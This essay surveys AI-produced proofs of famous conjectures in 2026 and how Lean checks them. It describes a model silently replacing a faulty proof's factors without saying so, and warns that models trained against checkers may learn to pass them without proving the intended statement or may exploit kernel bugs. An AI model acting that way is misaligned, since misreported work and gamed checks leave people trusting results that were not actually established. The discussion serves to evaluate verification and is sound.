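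So the four hours are evidence about publicity. Both companies had a proof within the same few weeks, after 47 years in which nobody had one, and that is the coincidence that needs explaining. It was the second such coincidence in a month. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both companies announced on 26 October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

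One explanation is that the two companies' models are similar and improved at a similar pace, so both became good enough at about the same time. Of the possible explanations, this one gives the most reason to expect more such results. If it is right, success depends on a model's general ability, other problems of this difficulty should be solved soon, and other laboratories will be able to do the same once their models catch up.

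The old tools that Computational Complexity finds in Anthropic's proof were just as available in 2025, so they can't explain the timing of the proofs on their own. A recent paper, such as the OpenAI manuscript that Anthropic cites, could explain it. If a recent result available to both models supplied a missing step, they may have succeeded because the problem had just become easier. In that case, they could repeat the success only on problems that earlier work had brought close to a solution.

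The other possibility is that one company heard about the other's work. That had happened in September.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on problems in fluid dynamics for almost a year with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set an unreleased model to work on all the Millennium problems still open and a few others. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes both sides' accounts of what followed.

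Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt. By his account, OpenAI eventually agreed that this was only after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions, which contained all the drafts for the project, and got no answer. OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

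OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the motive: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

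Even if OpenAI learned nothing about the method, the rumour was useful because it suggested that current AI could solve problems of this kind. That makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on an attempt. Mathematicians normally have to choose a problem without knowing whether anyone can solve it with existing tools. Willison compares this with computer security, where the rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to find it using agents.

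An attempt prompted by a rumour still has to produce a proof, so its success is good evidence that the model can prove hard theorems. In one respect it is better evidence of repeatability than an unprompted discovery, because the company chose when to try and got an answer within days. It is much weaker evidence that AI, or the people directing it, can tell which problems are ready to be solved. Forecasters also shouldn't treat the two successes as independent, since the second team might not have tried without the first.

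Nobody has shown that this happened with Valiant's conjecture. miho calls the two proofs independent but doesn't say on what grounds. If OpenAI's date of 6 November is right, Anthropic's release cannot have prompted OpenAI's attempt, but either company could still have heard privately about the other's progress. There was plenty of gossip. Five days after the releases, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of further results supposedly too dangerous to publish.

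### Two cryptography papers from one model

A smaller coincidence in July is easier to interpret because the researchers explained what they did. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that two teams submitted papers three hours apart proving the same result about unclonable encryption. This encryption uses quantum physics to prevent anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Earlier schemes were inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions, and the new papers removed both limitations.

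Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, had tried the problem a couple of years before and failed. In July, he and Amit Sahai of UCLA both heard a speaker raise it again at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Sahai took it up with Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara. Both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

Ragavan let the system, which runs four AI agents in parallel by default, work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. After several rounds it produced a proof and a rough draft, which he cleaned up. Ananth and Sahai instead ran the model inside a system built at UCLA that helps AI models propose and criticize solutions. Both papers credit the model with the core ideas.

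The two teams directed the model in quite different ways and reached the same theorem, so neither team's guidance was essential. Anyone who had the model and knew the question could probably have used it to reach the same result. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it".

The two cryptography papers are still evidence about only one model. Valiant's conjecture is a better test in this respect, because two companies trained the models separately. With the double result in October, this makes the models' similar ability the most likely main explanation for the November results, although a rumour or a recent paper may have determined which problem the companies tried and when.

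### Which kind of autonomy

The evidence suggests that the models worked autonomously on a problem someone else had stated. When given Valiant's conjecture to prove, they very probably found the main ideas themselves and turned them into complete proofs. This is enough for the argument's second premise, that AI found the proof.

The models may still have been supervised. Ragavan checked on his every two hours, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have said how often anyone stepped in. Anthropic's description of the work would still be accurate if a researcher had read the drafts every morning and stopped the hopeless attempts.

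There is even less reason to think that the models chose what to work on. In the comparable cases where we know who picked the problem, a person did. An employee proposed the Riemann hypothesis to Claude, OpenAI's researchers drew up a list after hearing a rumour, and the cryptographers picked their problem after going to a talk. Valiant's conjecture was an obvious choice, because specialists had regarded it as a central problem since 1979. Much of a scientist's skill lies in finding a question that is worth answering and possible to answer, and people had recognised decades earlier that this one was at least worth answering.

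## What the computer check establishes

Anthropic released its proof before any mathematician had checked it, and neither company's proof had been peer reviewed. The case that both proofs are correct is strong, and it rests on Lean. The same software may also help explain how AI models became able to produce such proofs.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file for the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even begins by defining a number n as even if n = k + k for some number k. It then gives the formal statement: for all m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. Given m = a + a and n = b + b, the proof supplies a + b as the required k and derives (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b) from the laws of addition.

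Lean treats the statement as a specification and the proof as an object that has to meet it. The kernel checks that it does, much as many programming languages check that a program never adds a number to a word. The check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

A long proof consists of thousands of such theorems, each building on earlier ones. The proof starts from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, and a single command lists the ones a theorem depends on.

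The kernel catches the usual mistakes in proofs, such as a missing case, a lemma applied outside its conditions or a slip in the algebra. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the 722 papers in the October release that it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak statistical evidence for Lean, because more than half of the 722 had none either, and three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six. The better reason to trust the formalized papers is that the kernel rejects any step that a wrong sign makes invalid.

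OpenAI's formalization is about six times as long as Anthropic's, by 新智元's count. The extra length does not make it more or less reliable, because the kernel checks every line. A person who trusts the kernel has to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a longtime advocate of Lean, explains how to judge AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks four questions:

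1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs a reader who understands the mathematics. For example, Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

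People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the theorem. A definition that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny demonstrates this with tiny Lean files that all compile. One defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, but omits the requirement that it be at least 2. The number 1 then counts as prime, and the proof is valid.

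| Trick | What the file appears to prove | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a false axiom | 2 + 2 = 5 | Listing the axioms |
| Leaving a placeholder instead of a proof | 2 + 2 = 5 | Listing the axioms |
| Using a number system whose only element is 0 | 2 + 2 = 5 | Reading the statement |
| Redefining the plus sign | 2 + 2 = 5 | Reading the definitions |
| Leaving a condition out of "prime" | 1 is prime | Reading the definition |
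| Switching off the kernel's check | 2 + 2 = 5 | Running the kernel again |

A formal version of Valiant's conjecture could go wrong in the same way. If the definition of a circuit left out multiplication, no circuit could compute the permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix or any larger one, and "every circuit for the permanent is large" would be true only because no such circuits existed. If the definition didn't let circuits reuse intermediate results, the mistake would be harder to notice, because the theorem would still be substantial but would apply only to formulas.

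There is not much to read in this case. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already defines polynomials and the permanent, so the new definitions mainly concern circuits and their size. Other statements require much more reading. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably have broken the proof somewhere.

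At release, only AIs had compared Anthropic's formal statement of VP ≠ VNP with its paper. Anthropic used the same procedure for its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, where the reviewers were "other instances of the same models", according to the paper as quoted by Novaknown. Copies of one model may misread a definition in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent readers. An hour of review by a complexity theorist who knows Lean would probably add more confidence than another hundred AI reviews.

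Compiling the code can require a large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

For the third question, Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file, and the tool checks that the finished code proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that may be "malicious", and puts all unreviewed AI-written proofs in that category. This precaution is sensible even if models have no bad intentions, because a model rewarded in training whenever a check passes may learn to pass it without proving the intended statement.

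### The kernel bugs of August 2026

A soundness bug is an error that lets the kernel accept a false theorem. One such bug is enough to make any statement provable, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers published reports on soundness bugs on 1 and 24 August 2026. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including in its kernel.

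The developers responded by strengthening the official kernel and shipping four others with Lean, so that users can check the same proof with several kernels. A false proof would then go undetected only if all of them accepted it. Claude wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. To guard against faults in the software that runs con-leche, the developers also made a version in another programming language. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so the extra checking takes little time.

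*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) gives an example of a thorough outside check. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code to compile all 175,187 modules of the proof and found that its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the proof's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so no definition in it had been quietly altered. Two independently written kernels accepted the full proof, one of them in under 28 minutes, and a separate program matched the theorems to their intended statements.

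Faisal reports that a second checker also validates Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof. The August bugs are therefore a poor reason to doubt the proof. They are more concerning when models are trained against a single kernel for months, because a model could learn to exploit a bug that no person has noticed.

### When Lean proves less than the paper

A more common problem is that the Lean code is valid but covers less than the paper. Buzzard counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more than it does.

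The gap between the paper and the Lean theorem is narrower for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of setting n on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis says that no algorithm can reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of n. According to Novaknown, the paper gives an algorithm whose exponent is of order n × log log n/√(log n). The exponent in the Lean theorem is larger by another factor of log log n. In both exponents, the factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the weaker Lean theorem also refutes the hypothesis.

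Both companies' Lean proofs also measured running time on a theoretical machine, while their papers described an ordinary computer. On 6 November, eleven days after pointing out this gap, an outside researcher, Carlos Toledo, reported checks that closed it. Claude agents wrote the bridging code, and some of the steps are still in prose.

The same thing happened in December with the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as the sphere for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's papers give infinitely many counterexamples, while the Lean proof covers one. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP likewise leaves out approximating circuits,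 which aren't part of Valiant's conjecture.

The part that Lean checked is enough for the conclusion in these cases, but it isn't always, so one has to check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026) examined a public repository presented as a proof of P = NP. The kernel accepted all 25 modules and the axioms were standard, but the theorems don't imply P = NP. They concern a method that combines clues from a logic puzzle up to four pieces at a time, and on some small puzzles with no solution it stops without an answer.

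### Objections to relying on Lean

Some critics think people trust these checks too much. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch calls the string theory critic Peter Woit a "Lean-skeptic". Gasarch worries less about bugs than about translation, since Lean may verify a different theorem from the one people had in mind. He adds that Lean has a good track record but is now in "uncharted territory".

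Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, make a different objection, that even if the theorem is right, the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is. They asked ChatGPT to put into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof.

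They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five because it sums a different series. They don't claim that the paper's version is false. They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, since resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a specialist from reading one short definition of a circuit.

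The objection is correct, but it barely weakens the argument about automation. Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. If the paper's proof differs from the Lean proof, the AI has still produced a valid proof in Lean. The difference matters more to people who rely on the paper to learn the method or to judge the originality of the ideas.

Aaronson wrote that Lean certifies the two VP ≠ VNP proofs to a level "considerably beyond" what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper. He also predicted that people would seize on unused code or small deviations from the paper to call the proofs fallacious. He is right about correctness. Journal referees seldom verify every step, and errors can last a long time even in prominent work. According to Novaknown, László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood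 for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error. But Lean does not check whether the definitions are the right ones or whether a reader can follow the argument, both of which a good referee considers.

### How much people have read

By 26 November no mathematician had fully checked Anthropic's proof by hand, according to 张, and nobody seems to have announced a full check by early December. That is unsurprising so soon after the release. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came out four weeks earlier, so it is a better guide to how quickly checking by hand is likely to proceed.

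OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its proof of that result, and he brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. *Science* reported that the first version of the paper was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. By 28 November the three reviewers had not issued a verdict or set a date for one. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, had read both companies' formal statements by hand but had not compared them with the papers.

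### Cheap verification

Lean's main importance for automated research is that it makes verification cheap, so a laboratory can afford a great many failures.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a given theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A thousand attempts then give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99%. If each attempt produced a 70-page paper, experts would have to read 350,000 pages to find the successes among five thousand attempts. A computer can check the attempts instead if each one has a formal version.

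Reliability matters as much as speed. Suppose a model produces one good proof in a thousand attempts. Even an excellent referee, who wrongly accepts only one bad proof in a hundred, would pass about ten bad proofs along with the good one, so an accepted proof would probably be wrong. A long search therefore needs a check that accepts bad proofs far less often than the model produces good ones. Lean can provide that if the formal statement is right and the kernel has no bug that the model can exploit.

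Quick checks also help within a single proof. If a proof has a thousand steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole proof is right only 37% of the time. Checking each step before building on it stops the errors from accumulating. It also lets many agents divide the work, since none has to rely on another's unchecked work. Anthropic used a team of agents this way to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which took about six billion output tokens.

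A laboratory can also use the results to train a model. The model writes many proofs of the same statement, the kernel marks each as valid or invalid, and training makes the choices that led to valid proofs more likely. Nobody has to grade the proofs, and the laboratory can move on to harder statements as the model improves. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way in 2024.

All of this depends on having a fixed statement to prove. The programmer Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, all that matters about the proof is that it exists. Valiant's conjecture suits this approach because people agreed on its statement decades ago. A model asked to find an interesting theorem could produce endless true but worthless ones that pass the kernel's check.

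Lean may have contributed less to the search for the November proofs than this suggests. Neither company has said whether its model used Lean while looking for the idea or only afterwards. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes solution before formalizing it. If the VP ≠ VNP work followed the same order, the models must have judged most of their half-finished ideas without Lean checking them. That would be more impressive than generating thousands of formal proofs until one passes, and the result would depend less on easy verification, at least after training.

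Mathematicians outside the large laboratories can now also verify proofs cheaply. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Buzzard says in his introduction to the post that he would probably not have believed this in 2024.

### Correct but not understood

A valid proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that the permanent is hard to compute. Mathematicians also want to know why, because the reason might help with P versus NP or show that the method cannot be extended further. The kernel's check does not provide that reason. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said of the Exponential Time Hypothesis papers that there was "no one who understands these papers".

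AI can help with explanation too. Fortnow found one of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, so he asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. But a computer can't easily check whether an explanation is illuminating, so progress in explanation still depends on people's judgment. Gasarch expects mathematicians to read, understand and, where necessary, fix the proofs, but he expects this to take time.

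The gap could widen if people formalize results faster than anyone can organize them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Part of their concern is practical, because later work has to build on earlier definitions.

Research could continue for some time without human understanding. An AI system can use a Lean theorem as a step in another proof even if no person has followed the argument behind it. But people would find it much harder to judge which problems the new methods might now solve, and would have to rely on the models for that too.

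## How the result compares with other AI mathematics

AI models had been solving well-known open problems for six months before they proved Valiant's conjecture. Someone who followed those results learns much from the new proofs only if the proofs went further. They could have settled a more important problem, needed a harder kind of argument, relied less on people, cost less or passed a better check.

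### From contest problems to research

AI laboratories began with contest problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems, which would have earned a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the time limit, a gold-medal score. *AI and Math State of the Art* points out that the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI arranged its own grading.

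Every Olympiad problem has a solution that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. A research problem may not have one, so early AI systems for research worked on questions where a computer can score every attempt, such as how many points can be placed on a grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs that generate possible solutions, then keeps and varies the programs that score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on a new problem every day or two for a few months in 2025.

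One early claim left mathematicians wary. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found ten papers in which people had already solved them.

A fairer test came in February 2026, when mathematicians from Stanford, Columbia, Harvard and several other universities published First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had solved but whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI claimed to have solved six. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) notes that some of the prompts gave real mathematical help. One included an instruction to try a specific technique, a "BSS barrier type argument", and a warning about where the difficulty would lie.

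### The results of 2026 side by side

| Result | Standing | Kind of solution | Human share | Cost | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture, May | Open since 1946 | Counterexample | Staff chose a batch of problems | Unknown | Mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Famous in algebra | Counterexample | A mathematician worked with the model | Unknown | Direct calculation possible |
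| OpenAI's ten results, August | Important in their fields | Mostly general proofs | Staff prepared the papers | About $2,000 in tokens | Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Proved in 1995 | Translation into Lean | Occasional instructions | 6 billion output tokens | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Millennium Prize problem | Counterexample | Earlier human method | Millions of dollars | Lean |
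| OpenAI's 372 results, October | Mixed, some central | All kinds | Usually one prompt | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro each | Lean for fewer than half the papers |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Standard assumption since 1999 | Algorithm | Unknown | Unknown | Lean, with expert review under way |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Most famous open problem in mathematics | General proof | An expert guided the early work | Unknown | Lean |
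| VP ≠ VNP, November | Central in complexity theory since 1979 | General lower bound | Apparently small | Unknown | Lean |
| Matrix multiplication exponent, October and November | Central for decades | Algorithm, then lower bound | Unknown | Unknown | Lean |
| Minimum spanning trees, November | Open for decades | Algorithm | Academics verified and simplified | Unknown | The academics |
| Invariant subspaces, December | Open for decades | Counterexample | Staff confirmed the argument | Unknown | Computer proof checkers |
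| One case of Cohen–Lenstra, December | Conjecture from the 1980s | General proof | A mathematician guided the agents | Unknown | Computer check of the main theorems |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, December | Major problem in topology | Counterexample | Unknown | Unknown | Lean |

### The counterexamples of May and July

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. In a square grid of n points, about 2n pairs are exactly one step apart. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For large n, the number of pairs at the same distance would stay below n^1.001, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. In May, an OpenAI model disproved this. The gain in the exponent is 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, a factor of n^0.014 is only about 25, but the conjecture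 ruled out any fixed gain in the exponent.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI had run a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems and that this was one it solved. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

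The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* credits Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who used Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it. This determinant is calculated from the map's derivatives and measures how much the map stretches small areas. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. One can confirm a counterexample by checking that its determinant is a nonzero constant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

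Both results fit a modest view of what AI can do, in which a model can try a huge number of candidates and needs only one that works. Bill Gasarch suggested in May that the unit-distance result might be a "perfect storm", because it was an interesting counterexample that needed only known mathematics, and that AI might not repeat it for a while. In September he conceded in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) that this view "did not age well".

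### General proofs before November

The August results had already gone beyond counterexamples. OpenAI chose ten problems where nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. By a rough count, four of the solutions mainly construct an object, such as a new kind of group or a colouring of a network. The other six prove something about every object of some type. The sphere-packing result, for example, is an upper limit on how densely equal spheres can be packed in high dimensions.

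Another of the six concerns games in which two players who cannot talk to each other answer a referee's questions. If even their best strategy sometimes loses a single game, they should almost never win every game when many are played at once. The new theorem proves this even when the players share quantum entanglement. Henry Yuen, who spent a couple of years on the problem in graduate school, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he had not known of the Jacobian conjecture before its disproof, but felt the importance of several of the August problems "in my bones".

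Also in August, Lech Mazur used an AI tool to prove Sendov's conjecture. The conjecture says that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie within distance 1 of the origin, then each zero is within distance 1 of a critical point, where the derivative is zero. For example, x² − 1 has zeros at 1 and −1 and a critical point at 0, which is at distance 1 from each. People had proved the conjecture up to degree 8, and Tao had proved it for all sufficiently large degrees without saying how large. The new proof covered the degrees in between, so AI completed work that people had begun.

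OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that computers cannot efficiently find good approximate answers to many problems. It also included a proof that programs with very little memory gain no essential power from random choices. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He added that none of the results brought a solution to P versus NP any closer.

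### How much computing and help the models needed

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. OpenAI's model found that it can. The company used about 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars, Axios reports, and they took 88 hours.

The agents built on an approach called forcing, developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which an outside force drives the fluid. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". OpenAI and the rival team of Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge disagree over credit, but Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on Córdoba's work.

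Four weeks later, a single agent produced almost all of OpenAI's October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI puts the average at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, whereas the Navier–Stokes run used about 880,000 agent-hours. The comparison shows that many publishable results no longer needed a multimillion-dollar effort. It doesn't show that the same task became cheaper, because the units are not quite comparable and Navier–Stokes was harder than the average October problem.

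Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is a different kind of achievement, because Claude followed a simplified version of a proof that Andrew Wiles had published in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same task, says we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The project is still evidence about whether agents can stay organized. Anthropic writes that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which theorems depended on which. They then proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. The human mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

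Nobody outside the two companies knows where VP ≠ VNP belongs on this scale. If a proof took three hours and one prompt, a laboratory could try every open problem of similar standing within days. If it took 10,000 agents, each attempt would be a major investment, and the laboratory would have to choose its problems carefully.

### The Riemann hypothesis, in August and in November

Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis is the best-documented case of AI failing on a famous problem and later succeeding. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, first asked Claude to try the problem, and Claude generated 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's arguments. According to Anthropic, Sumner mostly contributed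 encouragement such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about half a percent of what the Fermat project used. They produced only the better bound on the proportion of zeros that lie on the line. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

The proof came in November, but the three months don't measure only how fast the model improved, because two other things had changed. First, Alpöge is a number theorist, and by his own account he steered the early work. He had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right version of that setting for the real problem. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes in a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.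 Second, his timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had published on 6 October, so he and Claude had an ingredient that Claude had lacked in August.

A better model, an expert partner and a new published idea may each have been necessary. To find out how much each contributed, someone would have to rerun the August model with the expert and the new idea, or the November model without them.

VP ≠ VNP is a stronger example of automation than the Riemann hypothesis in terms of human contribution, because Anthropic names no human discoverer for it. The Riemann hypothesis is far more famous, but its Lean proof is 17 million lines long, against 73,000 for VP ≠ VNP, and came with a four-page note instead of a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). So a specialist can more easily understand what the AI did to prove VP ≠ VNP.

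### The two weeks after VP ≠ VNP

After the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, AI solved several more problems of similar standing in under two weeks. If the proofs had been a lucky success, a quiet period would probably have followed instead.

Sanjeev Khanna and colleagues posted their spanning-tree algorithm on the same day as the two proofs. The best earlier method that makes no random choices took about n × α(n) steps, where α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network people could build. The new method removes the α(n) factor, which makes almost no practical difference, although Aaronson calls the question a "huge open problem". The algorithm came from a publicly available model, so anyone with a subscription could have found it. This is not known to be true of any other November result in the table.

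On 24 November, OpenAI proved that its October method for multiplying matrices is essentially the best possible (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, which was surprising because many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. The matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the lower bound exceeds the size of the input by a factor of about n^0.25. Strassen's technique from 1973 gives at most a logarithmic factor for polynomials of moderate degree. Within two days, AI had published two lower bounds for general arithmetic circuits that went far beyond what half a century of human work had achieved.

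In December, Claude found a counterexample to a question about operators, which generalize matrices to infinite dimensions. Every square complex matrix with at least two rows maps some smaller nonzero space, such as a line, into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space does the same for some closed subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the answer in Claude's five-page paper is no.

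On the same day, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). In some number systems, factorization can fail to be unique. If one allows √−5, for example, 6 factors both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Cohen and Lenstra predicted how often each pattern of failure occurs. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, so the result is weaker evidence of autonomy, but it shows that a third company's models can contribute at this level. Two days later, OpenAI published its result on exotic four-dimensional spheres.

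### What a general lower bound adds

A model searching for a counterexample can test candidates as it goes, for instance by building arrangements of points and counting the equal distances. It has no such candidates to test when it is trying to prove a lower bound, such as that the permanent has no small circuits. Small cases don't help either, because the bound only becomes useful for very large matrices. The thousands of numerical checks that Claude's copies ran in August have no obvious equivalent here.

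The model therefore had to judge half-finished arguments mostly by reasoning about them. Lean may have supplied some of the missing feedback. Anthropic wrote in its account of the Fermat project that Claude had formalized many of its recent results while still working on the proofs, and that it appeared to use the partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses. With or without that help, the result is good evidence that a model can make progress on a long argument without numerical feedback.

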